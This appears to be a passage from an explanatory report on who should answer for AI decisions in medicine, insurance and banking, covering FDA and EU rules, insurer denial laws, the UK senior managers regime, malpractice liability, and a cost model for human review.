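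The first two versions can reach the market without FDA review, and many companies appear to design their products to avoid it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

Having a human reviewer does not always qualify a product for the exemption. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Both analyse images, so they fail the first criterion despite that review. The FDA has given both products a "breakthrough" designation, which helps a company through development and review but is not an approval.

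The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. In one of its examples of an exempt tool, the FDA expects the clinician to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines behind the recommendation. But a clinic may give her only two minutes per renewal. The software could well remain exempt even though she no longer has time for the review that justified the exemption.

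The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can check. In *Snitem* (C-329/16), the Court of Justice held in 2017 that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device, whereas the FDA lists drug interaction warnings among its exempt functions. The EU's Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The GDPR and the AI Act also apply, and member states decide who may practise medicine.

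### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August 2026. By then it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The web page for the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches the paper discusses.

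The paper plots risk on two axes. One is the device's activity, which has four levels in Mondaq's summary. At the lowest level, the device gives information, such as a risk score for heart disease, without directing anyone. At the second, its information directs an action, as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care does. At the third, it acts under a health professional's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts fully autonomously.

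The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. An AI that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that autonomously starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a suspected stroke. An unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does limited harm, but a clot-dissolving drug can cause fatal bleeding if the stroke was a bleed. Under this approach, how closely the FDA would examine a device depends on more than its autonomy.

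Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes to ISO 14971, an international standard for medical devices under which risk depends on the probability and severity of harm. As a device becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, and a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient. How much the probability rises depends on how many errors the reviewer would have caught. Suppose software makes ten errors in 1,000 prescription renewals. If it acts alone, ten patients get a wrong prescription. If a physician reviews the renewals and catches six of the errors, four patients do, but if she catches only one, nine still do.

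Some functions are hard to place, such as a chatbot conversation that can begin with general information and end with telling the patient what to do. The paper asks whether adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" makes that advice less directive. Mondaq also reports that the FDA may place measurement and laboratory-test functions higher on the consequence axis, because users often cannot check the basis for the result. A device that only informs could then face tougher scrutiny because users cannot properly review its output. The same concern underlies the decision-support exemption.

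The FDA is considering evaluating these devices in a way modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. Young doctors take exams and then practise under supervision, rather than being tested on every case they might meet. A company would likewise run benchmark tests of its device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then gather evidence that the device works in realistic conditions. It might do so by running the device silently alongside normal care, having clinicians judge its answers to real cases or, for the riskiest uses, conducting a randomised trial. The company would test the finished product, not just the general-purpose model inside it.

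Unlike a physician's knowledge, a device built on another company's model could change overnight when that company updates the model. The paper therefore suggests repeating the benchmarks after launch, having clinicians review samples of real outputs and watching for declining performance. In return, the FDA might accept more uncertainty before launch. Lenz doubts that it will, because the agency has suggested similar trade-offs for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

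Under the decision-support exemption, developers get lighter regulation by leaving the decision to a clinician. Competence-based evaluation could instead allow a device more independence if it tested well, but state licensing law would still be an obstacle.

Lawyers disagree about how much the law would have to change. Lenz thinks the proposed testing before launch fits existing processes, and that only the monitoring afterwards might need new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that the whole approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not explain which functions count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require.

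The FDA took comments until 19 October and received hundreds, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, though Covington warns that this could take months or years.

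### The federal push for autonomous care

Jewett reports in *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns* that the Trump administration is backing projects that use AI agents to diagnose patients and prescribe treatment. Some officials object that the change is too fast and the evidence of safety and effectiveness inadequate. They also worry about the influence of Silicon Valley investors who previously had little role in health policy.

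The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real patients without first getting the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. Since Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2025, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont have banned them. Depending on how those laws define a chatbot, a product in the federal pilot could be unlawful in several states.

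Supporters of faster deployment emphasise access to care. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that generative AI could reach underserved communities, and that badly calibrated rules would delay useful tools and discourage investment. This is a serious argument where patients would otherwise face a long wait or have no clinician, but it is weaker in a clinic where a physician can review the AI's draft.

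Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that standards for monitoring AI after launch are looser than they should be. She considers vendors responsible for keeping their products working well, but in her experience that does not always happen. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and physicians want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. A physician who can check whether a renewal suits her patient still has no way to test whether last week's update made the software worse.

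### When an insurer refuses to pay

The clearest rule on AI in healthcare applies to insurers. Before some treatments, a physician must ask the patient's insurer to agree that the care is medically necessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's circumstances. AI may still approve requests. Texas adopted a similar ban on automated denials in 2025.

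If an insurer's software wrongly approves a surgeon's request for a knee scan, the insurer pays for a scan the patient didn't need. If the software wrongly refuses, the patient has to appeal, pay for the scan herself or go without, and her knee may get worse in the meantime. The insurer can protect itself from the first mistake by adjusting its software. It has less reason to correct the second, because refusals save it money.

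An approval also follows the judgment of the surgeon, a licensed professional who has examined the patient and remains responsible for her care, whereas a refusal overrules him. A law that let software refuse alone would therefore let it overrule a physician on a medical question. Approvals can do harm too, because unnecessary treatment can injure patients and raise everyone's premiums, but at least one clinician has already judged the treatment worthwhile.

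SB 1120 therefore pushes insurers to let AI approve care on its own but have humans make any refusals, whereas lending law leaves that choice to the bank. A rejected borrower can usually try another lender, but a patient mid-treatment cannot easily change insurers. The patient's treatment also has the backing of a licensed professional, which the borrower's loan does not.

The California rule does not cover refusals for other reasons, such as a policy that excludes the treatment. State insurance law also generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves. And an insurer could comply with the rule by having a physician sign whatever refusals the software proposes. Utah's SB 319 addresses this by requiring health professionals to base their determinations on independent medical judgment rather than AI recommendations, according to Paubox. As with a bank's underwriters, a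 health professional's signature alone would not show independent judgment.

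## Why should a named person answer for the decision?

A lender that insists on a human decider where no law requires one usually appeals to accountability. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a decision goes wrong, someone must be able to explain it, correct it and bear a sanction.
2. Software can do none of these things in law.
3. A committee spreads the blame so thinly that none of its members acts.
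4. The institution should therefore name a person.

### Testing the premises

The first premise combines three jobs that different people can do. At the plumber's bank, an analyst could explain the refusal, a complaints team could reverse it and the bank could pay her compensation. The people doing these jobs don't need to see her application before the software refuses it, but the bank must assign the jobs in advance. The FCA found that some firms deployed AI tools before setting up governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to challenge decisions, according to National Law Review.

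Software cannot be held accountable for a decision, although it can list reasons and amend a record. No court can fine it, no medical board can take away its licence, and it has no money to compensate a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

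That case also shows that ruling out the software isn't enough to justify holding a named individual responsible. A company is a legal person, so customers can sue it and regulators can fine it. The further reason to name an individual is that penalties affect companies and individuals differently. Shareholders pay a bank's fine, perhaps years after the executives responsible have left, while an individual can lose her career.

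The best evidence for the third premise comes from British banking. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. AI creates the same risk because, according to Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation*, firms typically divide accountability for AI systems, and knowledge of them, among separate technology, operations, compliance and risk functions.

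An opinion article in American Banker argues that every bank should be able to name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes, "not the committee, not the function, the human". It cites Enron's risk committee and WorldCom's internal audit as controls that existed on paper but were not designed to challenge anyone. WorldCom is an awkward example, because its internal auditors uncovered the fraud. Groups can catch what one person would miss. A compliance officer on a committee might ask why a model refuses so many women returning from maternity leave, a question that may not occur to the head of credit risk. A bank can keep the committee and still name one person who must act on what it finds.

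A named person should therefore answer for the decision, but that person may not need to review each case. A bank's head of consumer credit risk can explain, correct and answer for a model that decides every application alone. An institution that rejects an autonomous system because "someone has to be accountable" needs a separate argument that the accountable person must approve each case.

### Two older precedents

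Banks have long separated the person who proposes a transaction from the person who approves it. One employee enters a payment and another releases it, so a thief needs an accomplice and a typing error goes through only if both people miss it. Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after letting Nick Leeson both trade in Singapore and run the office that settled his trades, which allowed him to hide his losses.

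Like any two-person approval, an underwriter's review of an AI's proposal works best when the underwriter has independent information. An underwriter who sees only the AI's summary has little. Adding more approvers does not fix this. In 2020, three people at Citibank approved a transaction that was meant to pay about $8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent them almost $900 million.

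A signed prescription identifies the professional who judged the treatment suitable. A patient harmed by the treatment knows whom to ask and whom to sue, and the medical board knows whose licence to examine. The signer does not bear all the responsibility, though. US federal rules on controlled substances make the prescriber responsible for proper prescribing and give the pharmacist who fills the prescription a corresponding responsibility.

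The prescription is a precedent for having a reviewer judge each case. The closest precedent for a named owner is the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime.

### The senior managers regime

Parliament created the regime after the 2013 report. It has covered banks since 2016 and now applies to most financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager before she starts, and the firm must set out in writing what she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can sanction her personally if it shows that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. The government first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began. Sanctions include fines, public censure and bans from the industry.

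When technology fails, a regulator can fine a named manager as well as the company. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Although he had not written the software or handled any customer's account, the regulator found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

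The same reasoning could apply to a credit model bought from a vendor. Suppose the bank's chief risk officer asks for the model's results for self-employed applicants before launch, sets a limit on unexplained changes in refusals and has someone check a sample every month. She then has a good defence even if the software wrongly refuses the plumber, though she would have a poor one if she had relied on the vendor's brochure instead. The strength of her defence doesn't depend on whether an underwriter read the application.

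It is harder to establish whether the regime changes behaviour. About 95% of the firms surveyed for the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' conduct. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor that, and the survey could not compare them with similar firms outside the regime.

### How much must a senior manager understand?

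In 2023 firms told regulators that existing governance structures and the senior managers regime were sufficient for AI, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. By January 2026 lawyers were less comfortable, and *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported calls for the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failings.

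The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. It urged the FCA to issue guidance by the end of the year on what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they are responsible for, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the committee wanted this guidance to be comprehensive and practical, and to cover the level of assurance expected.

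The regulators' responses were published on 16 April. The Bank of England denied that it was taking a "wait and see" approach and pointed to its 2023 principles on model risk, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA relied on its existing framework and had committed in March to publishing examples of good and poor practice. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) records the industry's complaint that holding managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome, though the FCA considers the expectation reasonable.

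The Mills Review, commissioned by the FCA's board, left the regime unchanged in July, though A&O Shearman expected clarification on how it applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*). The promised examples followed on 19 October. They include 20 case studies but create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Good practice includes senior managers seeking the information and expertise they need. A chief risk officer therefore doesn't have to understand a model's mathematics herself, but she should have someone who understands it, and she should question that person.

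This met only part of the committee's request. The examples are illustrative, so a manager still can't tell how much testing would protect her in an enforcement case. Some firms may prefer this uncertainty. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some of the industry body's members wanted scenarios, while others feared that clarification would lead to prescriptive rules.

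Uncertainty about what will count as reasonable favours AI that assists a person. Mondaq expects the regulator to ask more of firms as their AI becomes more autonomous. With an assisted system, a manager can at least show that an underwriter approved every refusal. That protects her, but it may also move the blame to the underwriter.

### The responsibility gap

People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this does not hold for machines that learn, because their behaviour comes partly from experience that their makers did not supply and cannot foresee. He reasoned that someone can fairly be blamed only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. If nobody meets those conditions, society must either give up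 such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm they cause.

For an ordinary credit model, the gap is narrower than this suggests. A lender usually finalizes the model and tests it on past loans before using it. The owner can't predict that the software will misread the plumber's two months without income, but she can know that it handles irregular incomes badly and decide whether to use it on the self-employed. She is responsible for that decision, much as a drug company is responsible for selling a medicine with known side effects even though it can't predict which patients will suffer them.

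The objection is stronger for AI agents, which choose their own sequence of steps, and for products whose underlying model the vendor can change at any time. The owner may have tested a different version from the one in use. She is still to blame if she let the vendor make changes without notice, but if she insisted on notice and the vendor ignored her, the vendor is to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

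The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. Popular accounts of both accidents centred on human error.

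The person who answers for a decision can share the blame with the company. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, who was alone in the car, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that sets in when people supervise automation, a failure that helped make her lapse likely.

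For a physician with 240 drafted renewals to sign in a day, signing could easily become a formality. If one of those renewals harms a patient, the record shows her name but not that of the manager who set her workload. Naming a person can thus close a responsibility gap on paper by putting that person in a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

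### Matching blame to control

The usual reply to both objections is that blame is fair only when the person had real control over the outcome, enough knowledge to use it and the authority to say no. The AMA takes a similar position in its non-binding framework for agentic AI, released on 13 October 2026. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, healthcare providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm.

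Applied to the man on lisinopril and spironolactone, the test gives different answers depending on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The record showed both medicines, and the physician signed without reading it | The physician, if she had time to read it |
| The clinic allowed two minutes per renewal | The clinic's management and the system's owner |
| The hospital never sent the clinic its new prescription | The hospital, and the clinic if it knew that its records were often late |
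| A software update disabled the check for drug interactions | The developer, and the owner if she skipped testing the update |

An institution needs more than a name on a form to hold someone responsible for a decision. A clinic, for example, must be able to show that its physician could have rejected the AI's draft without falling too far behind to catch up.

The AMA applied the idea to liability in an issue brief, which *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 2 November. The brief sets out distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. In it, the AMA argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. A speaker on an AMA panel in 2025 had placed more of the responsibility on physicians,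 saying that those who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. The two positions are compatible if physicians are responsible for their own judgment and others are responsible for the tool. The AMA lobbies for physicians, who gain when others take on more of the liability.

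Dividing blame among four parties creates a problem for the patient, who may have to work out which one failed before anyone compensates him. Another answer is that the institution should stay liable whatever the reviewer did. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA has consistently held that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or vendors. The patient can then claim from the clinic, and the clinic can argue with its supplier afterwards.

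This also gives the institution a reason to fix the workload, not just replace the physician. But many US physicians are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold a hospital liable for their mistakes. An institution may also recover little of what it pays. According to the American Banker article, vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees, and since January insurers have been able to use standard terms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

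### Malpractice when a physician uses AI

A patient who sues for malpractice must generally show that the physician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused an injury. Price, Gerke and Cohen worked through the consequences for AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They considered whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is right and whether the physician follows it:

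| The AI's advice | If the physician follows it | If the physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, correct | Good outcome | Injury, and liability |
| Standard care, wrong | Injury, but no liability | Good outcome |
| Unusual care, correct | Good outcome | Injury, but no liability |
| Unusual care, wrong | Injury, and liability | Good outcome |

A physician is liable only when she departs from standard care and the patient is injured, so her safest course is to use AI to confirm what she would have done anyway. That discards much of AI's value, because it helps most when it identifies a patient who needs unusual care. This analysis assumes that the standard of care doesn't change. If most competent physicians come to rely on a tool, ignoring it could become negligent.

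Courts have had little chance to decide who is liable when AI errs. Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) found only 51 US decisions about physical injuries linked to software, and many of these did not involve AI. A World Health Organization survey found that fewer than one in ten countries in its European region had liability standards for AI errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*. In an AMA survey covered by HIT Consultant (2026), physicians ranked a clear liability framework as their highest regulatory priority.

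### How jurors see it

In the United States, juries decide the malpractice cases that reach trial. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how lay people might judge such cases in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the physician. This second result differs from the legal analysis, under which a physician who provides standard care should be safe.

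In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a hypothetical radiologist sued by a patient for missing an abnormality. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% if he had used no AI and 50% if the AI had missed it too. When he had missed a cancer, the corresponding figures were about 79%, 65% and 64%. Compared with using no AI, the radiologist fared worse if the AI had found the abnormality, but there was no statistically clear benefit to him if the AI had missed it too. Participants were generally more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

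Each time a reviewer overrides the AI, the override creates a record that a lawyer can later show to a jury, while agreeing with the AI earns the reviewer little credit. Physicians who understand this may follow the AI to protect themselves, which would weaken the independent judgment that an assisted workflow is supposed to add. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a brief in JAMA Health Forum that calls physicians' position "no-win" because they must rely on opaque tools while being fully accountable for the outcome.

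Both experiments used short written stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, and most claims never reach a jury. The results are therefore better evidence of what a physician has reason to fear than of what courts will decide.

On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such a law would make it safer for physicians to override a wrong recommendation. If it had no exceptions, it would also protect a radiologist who carelessly dismissed a correct warning, and the patient would have no claim against him.

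### When liability reaches the developer

When AI assists a clinician, most of the liability stays with the clinician and the hospital. The developer can say that it supplied information and that a trained professional decided what to do with it. US courts have long accepted a version of this defence from drug makers, who can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing physician. Courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product, which makes it harder to sue developers under the rules for defective goods. The hospital can itself be liable for choosing a poor tool, failing to install an update or not training its staff.

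When software decides alone, no professional in the clinic has judged the case, so a lawyer looking for the cause of a wrong prescription will turn to the software's design and testing, and to the clinic's decision to use it. The AMA has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and insure themselves against it. At least one company, Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability and carries malpractice insurance for its software, which detects diabetic eye disease without a physician reading the images. The AMA's policy of November 2026 is broader and puts liability for any defective clinical AI product on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026, whether or not a clinician reviews the output.

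These rules give each party reasons to prefer one design. A developer that sells a drafting tool leaves much of the risk with its customers, while one that sells an autonomous system has to price and insure that risk itself. A hospital may want a physician to sign off because her signature and malpractice insurance help protect it from claims. These reasons apply whether or not the physician makes the patient safer. A viewpoint in JAMA predicts that AI alone is likely to outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI in cognitive medical tasks, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Two of its authors have a stake in this, one as the head of an AI healthcare company and the other as a venture capitalist. But if they are right about even some tasks, keeping a physician in the loop for those tasks so that someone can be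 sued would give patients worse care. An insured developer and a named owner could provide the accountability instead.

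## How do autonomy, the reviewer's responsibility and reversibility affect one another?

An insured developer and a named owner can answer for a harmful decision, but they can't always repair the harm. Checking each decision before it takes effect may therefore still be worthwhile, depending on how many errors the reviewer catches and how much of the harm people would have undone anyway. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these quantities combine.

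### A model of one review

The model compares an autonomous system, whose errors people can correct only afterwards, with the same system plus a reviewer who sees each case first.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI makes a harmful error | 2% |
| H | Harm of that error if nobody corrects it | $10,000 |
| u | Share of the harm that later correction undoes | varies |
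| d | Share of errors the reviewer catches | varies |
| f | Share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns | 1% |
| K | Harm of each wrongly overturned output | $2,000 |
| c | Cost of review and delay per case | $15 |

Prior review pays when

p·d·H·(1 − u) > (1 − p)·f·K + c

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents per case, excluding harm that later correction would have undone. The right side is the harm she causes by overturning correct outputs, plus the cost of her work and the delay.

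In 1,000 cases the AI makes 20 harmful errors. The reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of the 980 correct decisions, which does $19,600 of harm, and her reviews cost $15,000, for a total of $34.60 per case. Suppose she also catches half of the harmful errors. If later correction would have undone 90% of the harm, catching these ten errors saves only $1,000 per error, which averages $10 per case reviewed. If it would have undone 10%, catching them saves $9,000 per error, which averages $90 per case reviewed.

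| Harm undone later (u) | Errors caught (d) | Harm prevented per case | Does it exceed $34.60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $10 | No |
| 90% | 100% | $20 | No |
| 10% | 50% | $90 | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | $18 | No |

Even a reviewer who catches every error isn't worth her cost when people can undo most of the harm later. If they can undo only 10% of it, she still has to catch about 19% of the errors to break even. An institution that requires human sign-off because a decision is irreversible therefore also has to show that its reviewers catch enough errors.

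A reviewer's ability to catch errors is worth more when the harm is harder to undo. Catching one more error in every 100 is worth $1.80 per case when later correction undoes 10% of the harm, but only 20 cents when it undoes 90%. Suppose a physician's time costs $180 an hour and her clinic raises the time for each renewal from two minutes to ten, which adds $24. If correction undoes only 10% of the harm, the extra time is worth its cost when she catches at least 14 more errors in every 100. If correction undoes 90%, no improvement could justify the extra time, because even catching 100 more errors in every 100 would save only $20 per case.

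The reviewer's responsibility matters because it can change d and f, but naming her changes neither if her review is only nominal. Fear of blame may make her check more carefully, but it may also make her refuse safe renewals. If she wrongly overturns 5% of correct outputs instead of 1%, the right side rises to $113. Her reviews then do more harm than good, even if she catches half the errors and the harm is mostly permanent.

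The case for review also weakens as the software improves. If 10% of the harm is undone later, a reviewer who catches half the errors is worthwhile when the AI errs in more than about 0.8% of cases. For a reviewer who catches one error in ten, the threshold is about 3.8%.

### What a review costs

There are few published figures on the cost of review. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB reports that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. He warns that requiring approval too broadly can cancel the savings from automation.

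The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). McKinsey writes that tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, "frequently" account for 20 to 25% of the variable costs of such an agent, and oversight for most of the rest. It doesn't say how many banks it studied or how it calculated these shares. The shares also exclude fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller part of the total cost. Answering customers' questions also differs from deciding on loans.

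Human oversight can be affordable even when it makes up a large share of the total cost, as long as that total is small. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, yet the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

McKinsey's other numbers give a rough estimate of the cost of one review. In one example, an agent that signs up 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling that number adds about $5,000, or $2 for each extra customer. McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of sign-ups. If oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the $2, each review costs between $7 and $15. The estimate mixes figures from different examples and leaves out the cost of delay, but it suggests that $15 is not an absurd value for c in simple banking work.

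Reviewing only some of the cases can make even a weak reviewer worthwhile. Suppose the software flags a tenth of its cases as doubtful, and these contain half of its errors. The error rate among the flagged cases is then 10%. If the harm is mostly permanent, a reviewer who catches one error in ten prevents $90 of harm per flagged case, and each review costs $33. She would prevent only about $10 of harm per unflagged case.

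This works only if the software can detect when it is likely to be wrong. The renewal software has no basis for flagging the man on lisinopril, because his spironolactone is missing from the record. The bank's model might assign a high probability that the plumber's two months without income mean a failing business.

### A rule built on reversibility

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, also advises more formal and robust oversight for high-risk processing and accepts lighter approaches for the rest (EDPS, 2026). It adds that how well oversight works depends significantly on its design.

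Canada's federal government has turned this idea into a rule for its own departments. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels:

| Level | Impact on people | Typical reversibility | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system |
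| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human |

Departments use a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, to determine a system's level. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and a score above 50% puts a system in Level III or IV. Reversibility is one of many considerations, along with the sensitivity of the data and whether the algorithm can explain its outputs.

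A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards may deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a benefits system that scores 88 points, or 52%, is at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 75 points, or 44%, which puts it at Level II, where the system may decide alone. The process for challenging a decision is one of the safeguards that earn points, so a good appeals process can help a department do without prior human approval. In the model's terms, the department raises u and saves c.

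The directive has no equivalent for d. It requires training for staff at the higher levels but sets no minimum for the errors they must catch. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that departments record human overrides and use them to find problems, which would at least produce some evidence. It also proposed making ways to challenge a decision "timely, effective, and easy to access". The government's June 2025 amendments to the directive included stronger testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

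### Reversible on paper and in practice

Access matters because u is the share of errors that anyone contests multiplied by the share of the harm that contesting undoes, allowing for challenges that fail or succeed too late. If contesting an error undoes 90% of its harm on average but people contest only one error in ten, later correction undoes just 9% of the harm overall. Decisions can therefore be nearly as permanent as if there were no appeals, even when everyone has the right to appeal.

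The best figures on this come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance, or 7.7% of all requests. Patients and their clinicians appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. So out of every 1,000 denials, insurers overturned about 93 at least in part and upheld about 22 on appeal, while the other 885 were not appealed.

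The four-fifths success rate on appeal may overstate the share of unchallenged denials that were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the required documents. An earlier federal review found that 13% of denied requests met the coverage rules of traditional Medicare, as O'Reilly reported for the AMA.

The two findings give a range for the share of wrong denials that appeals correct. If 130 of every 1,000 denials were wrong and all 93 reversals were among them, appeals corrected about 70% of the errors. If the unchallenged denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, appeals corrected less than 12%. The range is only rough, because the reports cover different years and use different tests of a wrong denial. But the two estimates are far enough apart to affect whether an insurer can rely on appeals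 or needs review before a denial.

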